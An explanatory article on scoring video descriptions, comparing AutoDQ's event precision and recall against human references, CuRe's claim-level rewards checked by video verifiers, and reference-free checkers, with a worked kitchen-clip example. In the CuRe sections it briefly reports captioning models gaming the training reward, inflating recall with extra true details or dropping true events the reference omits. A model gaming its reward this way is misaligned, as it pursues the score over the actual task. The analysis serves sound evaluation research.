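# Scoring video descriptions event by event against reference annotations

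## Video descriptions, reference annotations and event scores

Video description is the task of writing what happens in a video in ordinary language. *Video Description*, a survey by Aafaq, Mian and colleagues (2018), dates the first attempt to 1991, when a program assigned verbs to vehicle movements in traffic scenes. Today the descriptions usually come from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images or video together with text. They can help blind people follow a film, and developers use large numbers of them to train other models that interpret or generate video.

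Aafaq and colleagues reserved "captioning" for a single sentence about a short clip and used "description" for a longer narrative. Later papers dropped that distinction, and a caption now means any description the model under test generates, whatever its length. An evaluator checks the caption against a reference description, or reference, which a human annotator usually wrote.

*Tarsier* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a family of video description models, requires a detailed description to be comprehensive, covering every notable event, and faithful, adding none that did not happen. A caption can therefore fail by omission, leaving out an event in the video, or by hallucination, stating something false about the video. The two faults trade off, because a model that writes one cautious sentence will seldom hallucinate but will omit nearly everything. The task is harder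 when movements are small or quick, and when clips contain several people, several events and cuts between shots.

### Why there is no single right answer

Two people who watch the same clip will write different descriptions, and both can be correct. Aafaq and colleagues attribute the differences to what people choose to mention and how they choose to word it. They print six human captions of one clip of an aeroplane. One is just "A jet is flying", another includes the airline and the colour of the sky, and a third describes the plane as banking.

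The first choice matters more with longer descriptions. *Video-ChatGPT* (2023), a paper on an early chatbot for video, prints some short existing annotations beside the detailed versions that annotators made from them. The short annotation of a horse-grooming video covers pictures of tools, a woman talking to the camera, and the woman brushing the horse's mane. The long one adds that she shows the raised edge of the brush, works from the top of the horse down to its legs, and explains how to clean the brush afterwards. The long annotation would support a caption that included the cleaning advice, but the short one would not.

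A longer annotation isn't guaranteed to be complete either. In another pair, for a video of people decorating a Christmas tree, the short annotation includes two people turning the lights off, but the long one omits this despite being several times the length. An event that happens in the video but is missing from the reference is an annotation gap. Annotators can't record everything, so most references for busy clips probably have some gaps.

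Older scoring methods don't handle this freedom well. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the caption's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. CIDEr, made for image captions, also compares word sequences but gives less weight to those that are common across the dataset. Aafaq and colleagues scored a sentence about an elderly man showing how to play the piano, then replaced "elderly" with "old" and "showing" with "demonstrating". BLEU fell from 0.47 to 0.37 and CIDEr from 0.53 to 0.43, even though the synonyms were harmless. Adding a woman who does not appear in the reference, a possible hallucination, lowered the scores less, to 0.40 and 0.47. A common alternative is to ask a language model for a grade. *Video-ChatGPT* used GPT-3.5 to rate answers from 1 to 5 on aspects such as correctness and detail. Wang and colleagues object that the grades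 are ambiguous and the scale is uncalibrated. The objection still applies to a prompt in *Benchmarking and Learning Object-Centric Procedural Understanding in Instructional Videos* (2025), where a 3 out of 5 for detail allows for minor "omissions or discrepancies", so the same grade can mean that a description left out an event or misreported one.

### Counting units of content

Researchers evaluating text summaries met the same difficulty two decades earlier. The Document Understanding Conference, a series of evaluations of summarisation systems, scored each summary against a single human-written one. Scored this way, some human summaries received as little as 0.1 and some machine summaries as much as 0.5. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed the Pyramid method, which assumes that no single best summary exists.

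The method needs several people to summarise the same documents. Annotators then mark each piece of content the summaries express, whatever the wording. Each piece, called a summary content unit, is no bigger than a clause, and its weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In a set about the Lockerbie bombing, the unit stating that two Libyans were officially accused had a weight of four because all four summaries included it. The 1991 date of the indictment appeared in only three, so that unit had a weight of three. To score a new summary, the evaluator adds up the weights of its units and divides by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

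Nenkova and Passonneau also measured how many references the method needs. Four summaries of 100 words yielded 34 to 40 distinct units, and ten yielded about 60, so more summaries still added new content. When they ranked five summaries by a single reference, the ranking correlated on average at only 0.41 with the ranking from nine references. With four references, the correlation reached 0.87. They settled on four or five references as a reasonable compromise between labour and stability. Event scoring for video adopted the small units without requiring several references, and Wang and colleagues' test set has one human annotation per clip.

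*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to text that language models compose freely. It splits model-written biographies into atomic facts (short sentences with one piece of information each) and computes the percentage that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58%. Splitting allows partial credit for sentences that mix supported and unsupported facts, which made up 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, so whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit.

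FActScore drops the weights of the Pyramid method, so a trivial fact counts as much as a central one. It also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less, as Min and colleagues point out. Finally, it measures support from a chosen source rather than truth. When Min and colleagues examined 30 statements by the search-based system PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported, a tenth were annotation errors. One concerned a man's work for the newspaper *Românul*, which the newspaper's Wikipedia page confirms but the man's page does not mention. Such cases will be more common with a reference description of about sixty words, which contains far less information than Wikipedia.

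*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) describes FaithScore, a 2023 method that splits a vision-language model's output in the same way and checks the pieces against an image. For video, Wang and colleagues developed AutoDQ, which uses events as the units. It also calculates the share of the reference that the caption covers, which the earlier methods left out.

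### Events, support and the two ratios

An event is one action, motion or change, stated in a short sentence that cannot be split further. "The woman pours milk into a glass" is an event, but "The kitchen is white" is not, because it describes a state. Wang and colleagues also exclude scene cuts and camera movements. A claim is any single checkable statement in a caption, so both example sentences are claims. In decomposition, a language model turns a text into a list of events or claims.

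After decomposition, scoring against a reference uses a judge model, a language model that works from text alone, to decide whether a text supports an event. The judge tests for entailment. A text entails a statement if the truth of the text makes the statement true. For example, "She takes the milk from the fridge and pours a glass" entails "the woman pours milk", contradicts "the woman leaves the milk in the fridge", and is neutral towards "the woman closes the window", which it neither entails nor contradicts. Only entailment counts as support, so a neutral event lowers the score as much as a contradicted one, even though it may well have happened.

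Event precision is the share of the caption's events that the reference supports. Event recall is the share of the reference's events that the caption supports. If the reference were a complete record of the video, hallucinations would lower precision and omissions would lower recall. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. A caption with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.18, so a model cannot make up for omitting almost everything by being right about the little it reports.

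### An invented clip

With a complete list of the events in a clip, one could compute the same ratios against the video itself. Real footage does not come with such a list, so the example below uses an invented clip in which exactly ten events happen. The annotator wrote down six of them. The two captions come from two imaginary models.

| Event | In the video | In the reference | In caption A | In caption B |
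|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman enters the kitchen | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| She switches on the light | yes | yes | no | no |
| She takes milk from the fridge | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| She pours it into a glass | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| She sets the bottle down | yes | no | yes | no |
| A cat jumps onto the counter | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The cat sniffs the glass | yes | no | yes | no |
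| She strokes the cat | yes | no | yes | no |
| She laughs | yes | yes | no | no |
| She closes the window | yes | no | no | no |
| She drinks the milk | no | no | yes | yes |

The clip contains ten events. Caption A reports eight events, seven of which happened, so its precision against the video is 7/8 and its recall is 7/10. Caption B reports five events, four of which happened, so its precision is 4/5 and its recall is 4/10. The F1 score is 0.78 for A and 0.53 for B.

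B is A with three true statements removed. A is more accurate and more complete, so a scoring method that ranks B first is wrong about this pair, whether it favors caution or detail. The mistake is easy to make from text alone, because the reference mentions neither the woman drinking the milk nor her setting down the bottle.

### Scores used in training

Developers also use scores of this kind to train captioning models, so a scoring error can affect what a model learns as well as where it ranks. In reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs, a scoring procedure assigns each one a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. If the procedure gives higher rewards to captions like B, the model will learn to write captions like B.

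*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the training method of the same name, DPO, which uses pairs of outputs for the same input, one labelled better and one worse. DPO raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, and it needs neither a separate model to predict rewards nor new outputs during training. For captions, an event score can provide the labels.

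Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the explicit reward. It samples several outputs for one input, scores them all, and favours those that score above the group's average. For example, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) sample eight captions for each video in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*.

### What to check a caption against

Current work judges captions against three different standards. Wang and colleagues check the caption's events against a human-written reference, and the reference's events against the caption. Gao and colleagues use a video verifier, a vision-language model that checks each claim against the footage. They treat their reference, which another model wrote, as only a partial account of the video. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference description and measures how many fixed multiple-choice questions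 about the video a language model can answer from the caption alone.

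## The case for scoring against human-written events

Scoring a video description requires knowing what happened in the video. In Wang and colleagues' AutoDQ method, a person establishes this once by watching the clip and writing a description. All later scoring compares the captions with that description.

The main advantage of human-written events is that they are independent of the model under test. A vision-language model that checks a caption against the footage may overlook the same quick movement as the model that wrote the caption. Human annotators make mistakes too, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the model. They also decide which events are worth mentioning. A few seconds of film can contain many blinks and shifts of weight, and if each counted as much as a fall from a cliff, event recall would mean little.

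The judge's task is also comparatively easy. Once the reference exists, the judge can decide whether a sixty-word paragraph supports "the girl closed the door" without processing the video, and Wang and colleagues point out that event extraction and entailment are both well-studied language tasks. The procedure also lists each event with a verdict, so a researcher who doubts a score can check the verdicts behind it.

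How far these advantages hold in practice depends on the references and on the instructions that the language models receive.

### The DREAM-1K references

Wang and colleagues published AutoDQ together with DREAM-1K (Description with Rich Events, Actions, and Motions), a test set of 1,000 clips with one human description each. They wanted harder material than MSR-VTT and VATEX, two older captioning datasets whose clips typically show one subject performing one main action in a single shot. A model can recognise many of the actions in those datasets from a still image, without following any movement. Each DREAM-1K clip contains at least one event that cannot be recognised from a single frame. The team hand-picked the clips from the internet to avoid overlap with public training data.

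The clips come from five kinds of source, with 200 clips from each. The figures below are averages per clip.

| Source | Length (seconds) | Words in reference | Events | Subjects | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-action films | 7.3 | 47.5 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Animated films | 6.1 | 56.7 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| YouTube videos | 7.8 | 81.0 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| TikTok-style short videos | 9.5 | 67.2 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
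| Stock videos | 13.7 | 43.9 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| All | 8.9 | 59.3 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The references for animated films contain about one event per second, compared with one every two and a half seconds for stock videos. Individual clips differ far more. Clips in the released data, *DREAM 1K*, last from 1.29 to 49.3 seconds. One animated clip of just under five seconds has two events, in which some animals jump into a yellow pipe and a bird jumps off a platform. Another of almost the same length, in which black dogs surround a frightened little dog, has ten events.

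According to Wang and colleagues, the annotations cover all events, actions and motions. But an outside review in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) found no detailed public guideline for the annotators and no description of quality control. The reviewers saw clear signs of human writing, such as uneven phrasing, but also occasional hallucinations. Some descriptions place something to a person's right when it is on the right of the frame, and some call a person "the object". One describes multicoloured hair as green.

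According to the review, the references also often omit camera motion and rarely describe appearance fully. These omissions matter little for event scores, because AutoDQ is supposed to ignore both. Wrong positions and vague references are more serious, because a judge that works from text alone cannot recover what the annotator meant. The review shows that the references are fallible, but it gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how much the errors change the scores. It also seems to take part of its account of the annotation policy from Wang and colleagues' description of their training data, so it can't settle what instructions DREAM-1K's annotators had.

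### Extracting the events

AutoDQ scores a caption in four operations:

1. A language model extracts a list of events from the reference.
2. It extracts a list of events from the caption in the same way.
3. The judge model checks each reference event against the full text of the caption, which gives event recall.
4. The judge model checks each caption event against the full text of the reference, which gives event precision.

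The annotator writes a paragraph, and a language model extracts events from it. Wang and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, for both extraction and judging. The released data include a list of events for each reference, so an evaluator can calculate every model's recall against the same list.

The extraction prompt, which Wang and colleagues print in full, limits each list to ten key events. Each event must be a single action or movement, and the list must leave out static information, scene cuts, camera motions and repeats. The model writes each event as a sentence of at most ten words, with a subject, a predicate and optionally an object. It also has to drop unnecessary details of appearance and replace pronouns with the nouns they stand for.

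The rule on pronouns is necessary because each event has to make sense outside its paragraph. In one animated clip, a girl comes out of a door and closes it again. The annotator wrote "she closed the door", and the stored event is "The girl closed the door". If the pronoun had been left in, a caption saying that some other woman closed the door might have earned credit.

Splitting compound actions allows partial credit. A beaver that bends down, picks up an object and pushes it towards a fox's face yields three events, so a caption that misses only the push still covers two. The rule on appearance keeps the score focused on what happens. In another clip, a man in a yellow jacket steps forward and crosses his arms. The stored events refer to him only as "the man", so a caption that got the colour of the jacket wrong would probably lose no credit.

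The model doesn't always follow its instructions. One stored list includes a camera panning right in an old workshop, and another includes snow covering the ground. A caption that correctly describes every action in those clips could still lose recall for omitting a camera movement or a static detail. The ten-event limit also means the model must select which events to keep when a description contains more than ten.

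### Checking each event against the other text

In the entailment step, the judge receives one description and the list of events from the other. It labels each event as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and gives a reason.

The judge compares each event with the whole description, so events don't have to be matched one to one. One clip shows a woman smashing a window with a hammer. Its stored list contains the smashing and the shattering of the window as separate events. The single sentence "a woman breaks the window with a hammer" could support both. One-to-one matching would count one of them as missing because the caption combines them.

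*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) describes VideoCap-R1, a 2025 method for training captioning models. For one of its scores, VideoCap-R1 extracts actions and attributes from the model's intermediate reasoning and pairs them with the correct ones by bipartite matching, in which each item has at most one partner. For the finished caption, it instead uses an event score based on AutoDQ.

Checking each event against the whole text can miss mistakes in order, because the judge considers each event separately and the ratios do not measure order. If the girl yells and then closes the door, a caption that reverses the two actions still supports both events equally well. The mistake would lower the score only if the wording of an event included the order.

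Precision and recall both count neutral and contradicted events as unsupported. An evaluator could use the labels to report contradictions separately, but the published ratios combine the two. *video-SALMONN 2* (2025) uses GPT-3.5 to compare captions with a list of correct events. It separates misdescribed events from those absent from the list, then counts both as hallucination.

### Scoring caption A

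Caption A from the invented kitchen clip shows how the ratios work. Its eight events go to the judge together with the reference description.

| Event in caption A | Supported by the reference | True of the video |
|---|---|---|
| A woman enters the kitchen | yes | yes |
| She takes milk from the fridge | yes | yes |
| She pours it into a glass | yes | yes |
| She sets the bottle down | no | yes |
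| A cat jumps onto the counter | yes | yes |
| The cat sniffs the glass | no | yes |
| She strokes the cat | no | yes |
| She drinks the milk | no | no |

The reference supports four of the eight events, so precision is 4/8, or 50%. In the other direction, the judge checks the six reference events against the caption. The caption supports four and omits the woman switching on the light and laughing, so recall is 4/6, or 66.7%. The harmonic mean gives an F1 of

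2 × 0.5 × 0.667 / (0.5 + 0.667) = 0.571, or 57.1%.

Both ratios have a numerator of four because every supported event in this example has exactly one counterpart. With real captions, the two numerators can differ.

Measured against the video itself, caption A had a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 70%. Scoring against the reference therefore gets recall nearly right but precision badly wrong. Three of the four unsupported events happened in the video, but the judge cannot distinguish them from the fourth, the drinking, which did not happen.

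One defense of AutoDQ is that all models are scored against the same reference, so missing annotations lower every precision score without necessarily changing the ranking. This holds if the models report unlisted true events at similar rates. Another is that its verdicts can be checked. In the table above, anyone with access to the clip could see within a minute that only one of the four rejected events is false, whereas a grade of 3 out of 5 would not show where to look. But benchmark scores are normally averages over hundreds of clips, and few people will check them event by event.

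Inspecting the references can also expose faults in them. In one DREAM-1K description, a dog stands on a drum, "wagging its tail to DJ", while a green creature plays the piano. The annotator probably meant that the dog was the DJ, as the data list only two subjects for the clip. But the stored events include "The DJ plays music", as if the DJ were a third character. A caption that correctly reported only the dog and the piano player might lose a quarter of its recall on this clip. Because the list is public, any user of the dataset can find and correct the error.

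### The 2024 results

Wang and colleagues used AutoDQ to compare their Tarsier models with proprietary and open models, and later added more systems to the official *DREAM-1K* leaderboard. Its newest entry dates from September 2024, and developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. A selection, in per cent:

| Model | Frames used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
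|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier2-7B (September 2024 version) | 16 | 41.5 | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 43.4 | 35.7 | 39.2 |
| Tarsier-34B | 8 | 41.4 | 32.4 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 per second | 37.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4V | 8 | 40.8 | 29.7 | 34.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 36.5 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| VITA | 16 | 40.2 | 22.6 | 28.9 |
| PLLaVA-34B | 16 | 38.4 | 22.3 | 28.2 |
| Video-LLaVA | 8 | 28.1 | 16.0 | 20.4 |

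GPT-4o had the highest precision on the leaderboard but came second on F1 because Tarsier2-7B covered more of the reference events. VITA, an open model, was more precise than Gemini 1.5 Pro but had much lower recall.

Some of the differences may come from the prompts. Wang and colleagues asked most models to describe the video in detail, but used the developer's recommended prompt where there was one. PLLaVA's prompt tells the model to leave out anything it is not sure about, which may partly explain why its precision was so much higher than its recall. Gemini's prompt directs it to focus on dynamic events, which are what AutoDQ counts. The number of frames also varied, so each row describes a combination of model, prompt and sampling method.

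The scores also show which material is difficult. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 44.0 on stock videos and 35.8 on animated films. Wang and colleagues also grouped the clips by the number of events, subjects and shots, and F1 generally fell as these numbers rose. A score that measures description quality should fall on more complex clips, although the references for those clips may also leave out more.

An event that the reference description doesn't support may still have happened, so GPT-4o's precision of 43.4% doesn't mean that the other 56.6% of its events were false. Wang and colleagues report no score for a second human description of the same clips, so it is hard to say how far a score of 40 is from the best a careful writer could achieve.

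### How the scores combine, and which model judges

An evaluator can combine the results of many clips by pooling all the events and calculating one ratio, or by calculating a ratio for each clip and taking the average. Suppose one caption covers both events in its reference and another covers one of the ten events in its reference. Pooling gives a recall of 3/12, or 25%, while averaging gives 55%.

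The published figures fit an average over clips. GPT-4o's recall was 37.8% on live-action films, 33.1% on animated films, 41.7% on stock videos, 31.7% on YouTube videos and 34.2% on short videos. The plain mean is 35.7%, which matches the overall score. Pooling all events would give more weight to categories with more events, and the result would be about 35.4%. The leaderboard could still have pooled events within each category, but an average over clips is the simpler explanation. In that case, the clip with the yellow pipe counts as much towards recall as the clip with ten events, so each of its two events has five times the weight of each of those ten.

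Wang and colleagues calculate F1 from precision and recall over the whole dataset. GPT-4o's F1 of 39.2 is the harmonic mean of 43.4 and 35.7, whereas averaging its five category F1 scores would give 39.1. Anyone repeating the calculation should use the category scores from the leaderboard, because the paper's results table mistakenly repeats GPT-4V's YouTube scores in GPT-4o's row. A reimplementation also needs a rule for empty event lists, because at least one released clip has no stored events, which makes its recall zero divided by zero.

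The leaderboard still lists gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 as the model for both steps, but some researchers now use others. *PercepCap* (2026), a paper on a captioning model, uses GPT-4.1 as the judge for DREAM-1K because the original evaluation service is no longer available. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* keeps Wang and colleagues' prompts but runs extraction and entailment on Qwen3-32B, an open model. Researchers can host an open model themselves, so they don't depend on a company to keep an old version online.

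*PercepCap* maintains that the choice of judge doesn't affect the validity of the comparison, citing results from a different captioning benchmark. *CapRiCorn-1K* (2026), a video captioning benchmark, provides some support. When its evaluators replaced GPT-4.1 with the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.998 or higher on all three of the benchmark's measures. The rankings stayed largely the same, but the absolute scores changed, and Qwen tended to score accuracy more conservatively.

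This is good evidence that two strong judges can rank models alike under one protocol, but weaker evidence about AutoDQ, because *CapRiCorn-1K* has its own protocol and the test did not include GPT-3.5, which is much older than either judge. Changing the judge may therefore do little harm within a study that rescores every model. Comparing a new score assigned by GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o's 39.2 from 2024 is much riskier, since part of the difference could come from the judge.

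### Who still reports the score

ByteDance, where Wang and colleagues developed AutoDQ, has continued to use it. *Tarsier2* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 42.0 on DREAM-1K, 2.8 points above GPT-4o's, and uses AutoDQ to select pairs of captions for DPO training. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) includes DREAM-1K among its video evaluations, with the prompt that Wang and colleagues used for Gemini.

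Papers on other captioning models also report results on DREAM-1K. *AVoCaDO* (2025), which presents a model that describes sound as well as pictures, uses it to test captions based on the pictures alone. *PercepCap* reports precision and recall as well as F1. Gao and colleagues report all three, even though they argue for checking claims against the footage. *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, a study of short serial dramas published in September 2026, tests AutoDQ as a training reward.

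This continued use shows that the method is practical and that researchers want to compare their models with earlier ones, but it is not independent evidence that the scores are right. Several of these papers also use other tests. *AVoCaDO*, *PercepCap*, and Gao and colleagues all include tests in which a language model answers questions about the video using only the caption.

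## The case for checking each claim against the video

AutoDQ uses the reference both to check whether a caption's statements are true and to determine which events the caption should include. Annotators tend to write down what matters in a clip, so the reference is a good guide to importance, but it leaves out too many events to be a reliable guide to truth. In the kitchen clip, only the footage shows that the woman set down the bottle but did not drink the milk. Gao and colleagues therefore check each statement against the video and use the reference only to judge which events matter.

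The choice of evidence can greatly change the result. In *DualFact+* (Oguz, Hamidullah and colleagues, 2026), people judged facts taken from model-written captions of instructional videos. They accepted 84.3% of simple facts about actions, ingredients, tools and places when checking against the video, but only 45.7% when checking against the reference caption.

Checking the footage also helps when the reference is wrong. If an annotator reports an event that never happened, AutoDQ rewards a caption that repeats the mistake, whereas a video verifier can reject the false claim.

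A verifier cannot fully replace the reference, because it checks only what the caption contains. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that compares each claim in an answer with a frame from the video. Some claims passed because they were true of the frame, even though they did not answer the question. The test covered only 40 claims about one animated video, but the problem comes from the system's design. A verifier can confirm that a woman enters the kitchen, but detecting that the caption omits everything she does next requires a list of what it should have included.

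### How CuRe scores a caption

Gao and colleagues designed Claim-Level Rubric Rewards (CuRe) as a reward for training captioning models. A language model splits the caption into claims and assigns each one to a category. Unlike AutoDQ's events, the claims include static facts and camera movements. The prompt's example splits a description of a city at night into separate claims that there are tall buildings, that the buildings have colourful lights and that vehicles are moving along the roads.

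The video verifier is Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open vision-language model. It receives up to 128 frames, sampled at two per second, and labels each claim as supported, conflicting or uncertain after writing a short analysis. Under the prompt, the model must not use common-sense inference and must choose "uncertain" when in doubt. Only supported claims earn credit. A claim counts as supported if it holds at any point in the video, so CuRe, like AutoDQ, can miss when a caption puts events in the wrong order.

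The same model then compares the supported claims with the claims in the reference. The reference comes from Gemini 3.0 Pro, a proprietary Google model, rather than a person, and Gemini also splits it into claims. Claims can match only within the same category, and each can have at most one match.

For a single category, let *n* be the number of claims in the caption, *s* the number that the verifier supports, *m* the number of supported claims with a match in the reference, and *g* the number of claims in the reference. The base ratios are:

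precision = s / n

recall = m / g

Precision depends on the video, while recall depends on both the video and the reference. Only claims that the verifier finds supported by the video can match the reference, so a caption that repeats one of Gemini's mistakes gets no credit unless the verifier makes the same mistake. But CuRe does not check the reference claims against the video, so if Gemini invents an event, a caption that correctly leaves it out loses recall.

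Matching within categories creates another difficulty. In the prompt's example, the buildings' colourful lights come under "attribute", but a Ferris wheel's blue lights come under "lighting". If the model put the same fact in different categories for the caption and the reference, the two claims could not match, and the caption would lose recall for a fact it reported correctly.

CuRe combines the categories in a weighted average. Actions and interactions have a weight of 1.8, because Gao and colleagues think detailed captions neglect them most often. Entities and relations have a weight of 1.2, and attributes and environment 1.0. The remaining five categories (camera, lighting, mood, visible text and visibility) have a weight of 0.8.

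These weights apply to whole categories, so a claim's influence also depends on how many others share its category. In a caption with ten action claims and one lighting claim, each action claim counts for 0.18, a tenth of 1.8, while the lighting claim counts for the full 0.8. An error about the lighting would lower precision more than four times as much as an error about an action, despite the higher weight for actions.

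The final score is 0.7 times precision plus 0.3 times recall, which favours accuracy over coverage.

### Half credit for true claims outside the reference

With the base ratios, a captioning model could raise its precision by adding safe but trivial statements, such as the colour of a wall. CuRe uses calibrated ratios to discourage this. A supported claim earns full credit if it matches the reference and a fraction *w* if it does not. Gao and colleagues set *w* to 0.5, so calibrated precision is:

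precision = (m + 0.5(s − m)) / n

Calibrated recall also gives some credit for supported claims outside the reference, but limits how many can count. Let *u* be the number of such claims or the number of unmatched reference claims, whichever is smaller. Then:

recall = (m + 0.5u) / (g + 0.5u)

Without the cap, a caption could push this ratio towards 100% by adding more and more true details. Gao and colleagues report that the captioning model may inflate recall this way when they remove the cap. With the cap, a caption that matches nothing in the reference cannot have a recall above one third, however many true claims it makes.

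A separate penalty applies to captions with more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference. It grows to a maximum of 0.2 when the caption has 2.5 times as many.

The two kitchen captions show the effect of the calibration. The table treats all the events as one category, uses the same six-event reference as before, and assumes the verifier and matcher make no mistakes. Caption A has 1.33 times as many events as the reference, so neither caption receives the length penalty.

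| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Events in caption | 8 | 5 |
| Supported by the video | 7 | 4 |
| Matched to the reference | 4 | 4 |
| Base precision | 7/8 = 0.875 | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| Base recall | 4/6 = 0.667 | 4/6 = 0.667 |
| **Base score** | **0.81** | **0.76** |
| Calibrated precision | 5.5/8 = 0.688 | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| Calibrated recall | 5/7 = 0.714 | 4/6 = 0.667 |
| **Calibrated score** | **0.70** | **0.76** |

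The base score puts A first, as it should. The calibrated score puts B first.

The reversal comes from calibrated precision. Suppose a caption has *n* claims and a calibrated precision of *p*, so its total credit is *np*. One more supported claim outside the reference changes its precision to:

(np + 0.5) / (n + 1)

This is a weighted average of the old precision *p*, with weight *n*, and 0.5, with weight 1, so it is lower than *p* whenever *p* is above 0.5. The base ratio adds 1 to the numerator instead of 0.5, so a supported claim can never lower it.

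B starts with a precision of 0.8, and adding each of the three true events that only A reports would pull it closer to 0.5. Together, the three events would lower precision by 0.1125, which reduces the score by 0.079 after weighting. They would also raise recall by 0.048, but this adds only 0.014 to the score. Adding the events one at a time would lower the score from 0.76 to 0.73, then 0.71, then 0.70.

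This result depends on the weights. All else equal, A would come first if unmatched claims earned more than about 0.73 credit, or if precision made up less than about 30% of the score. Gao and colleagues chose the values they used in preliminary experiments, without a systematic search.

The discount is reasonable when a caption contains padding, but the formula treats an important event missing from the reference the same way as the colour of a wall. Mentioning the woman stroking the cat earns half credit only because the reference leaves that event out. CuRe distinguishes this from a hallucination, which earns nothing, whereas AutoDQ rejects both. But a model trained on the calibrated reward can often increase its reward by leaving out a true event that the reference doesn't mention. The discount may still be useful in practice, since Gao and colleagues' model did better on DREAM-1K with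 the calibrated reward than with the base ratios.

### Checkers that use no reference

Some methods use no reference annotations. *FIFA* (2025) turns a text into questions, verifies the facts against the video and combines the results into a score. It uses the same procedure for captions of existing videos and for videos that a model generates from text.

Roy Dipta, Wu and Tripathi (2025), in *VC-Inspector*, trained a small model to grade a whole caption from 1 to 5 while watching the video. It also names the objects and actions it considers wrong. To get training examples, they had a language model replace some of the objects and actions in human-written captions from ActivityNet, a dataset of videos of human activities. The correct grade then follows from the number of replacements:

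score = 1 − (changed objects and actions / all objects and actions)

For example, if a caption has three objects and two actions, and two of the five are changed, its score is 0.6. Multiplying by four, adding one and rounding gives a grade of 3. Roy Dipta and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 44,000 such captions, spread evenly over the five grades.

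They tested the result on VATEX-Eval, in which three people rate each of six captions per video. They measured agreement with these ratings by Kendall's correlation, which compares how two methods order the captions and is 100 for a perfect match. The larger version scored 42.6, compared with 34.7 for the same model before training. G-VEval, which uses the much larger GPT-4o to grade captions, scored 39.4 without a reference.

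G-VEval can also use references, and its correlation rose to 44.9 with one reference and 48.1 with nine. Roy Dipta and colleagues took these figures from the original paper and could no longer access some of the videos, so the comparison with their own model is approximate. Still, G-VEval's improvement with references suggests that human descriptions contain information that a model does not reliably extract from the video.

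The smaller version of VC-Inspector also achieved 99.3% accuracy on ActivityNet-FOIL, where the task is to tell a correct caption from a copy with one wrong object. Its training task was similar and used captions from the same family of videos. Roy Dipta and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not explicitly model attributes, spatial relations or the fine-grained order of events.

Omissions are another weakness of VC-Inspector. Its training scores fall when an object or action is replaced, but no training example is marked down for leaving something out, so a short, accurate caption would probably score well. VC-Inspector is therefore better suited to detecting factual errors than to judging whether a description is complete.

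### How accurate are video verifiers?

CuRe's base score is only as reliable as its verifier. Gao and colleagues do not report how often their verifier is right, but other studies have measured this for similar models.

Oguz and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters to label individual facts as supported or refuted by a video. They tested it on correct facts from human annotations and on false versions written by a language model. Among these facts, relations between an action and its object, tool or place, such as "cut with knife", are the closest to events. The table also shows how well a text-only judge did when given the annotators' caption instead of the video.

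| Material | Type of fact | Checked against video (% correct) | Checked against caption (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Single roles, such as the tool | 88.1 | 98.9 |
| Cooking | Relations | 79.9 | 93.8 |
| Furniture crafting | Single roles, such as the tool | 79.9 | 94.8 |
| Furniture crafting | Relations | 78.3 | 98.0 |

The text task is easier partly because the correct facts came from the same captions. A high score on it shows that the judge can check facts against a caption, but it doesn't show that the caption is complete. The video scores are more troubling because the false facts were not especially subtle. The prompt used to generate them required tools with a clearly different function and ruled out closely related ingredients. A verifier that gets one in five of these relations wrong would probably do worse on subtler errors.

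Models are much less accurate when errors are harder to detect. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) gave models a true and a false statement about the same video and asked which was correct, so guessing would score 50%. Some false statements kept the event but changed a detail, such as whether some jars were partly hidden or fully visible when a phone first appeared. On these pairs, Qwen3-VL-32B chose correctly about 64% of the time and InternVL3.5-38B about 54%.

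People found the same material much easier. Two annotators working independently agreed on the truth of 98.2% of the statements. They also confirmed that the relevant evidence for at least 90% of the statements was visible in the frames the models received, so the models were missing visible evidence.

The clips in this test came from a benchmark designed to make models track objects over time, and choosing between two statements is a different task from labelling one. CuRe's verifier is also far larger than either model. The results do not give the verifier's error rate, but they show that a strong score on obvious errors is weak evidence of how well a model detects subtle ones.

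The type of error also matters when choosing a verifier. Some of Weng and Huang's false statements denied that an event had happened. InternVL did best on these, at 86.5%, but it scored 74.6% with the video removed, so much of its success came from the wording. They also examined 100 wrong answers from a separate model and found that 73 got the content wrong, while only 3 denied the event. Picking the verifier that was best at rejecting denials lowered accuracy on changed details by 8.9 percentage points.

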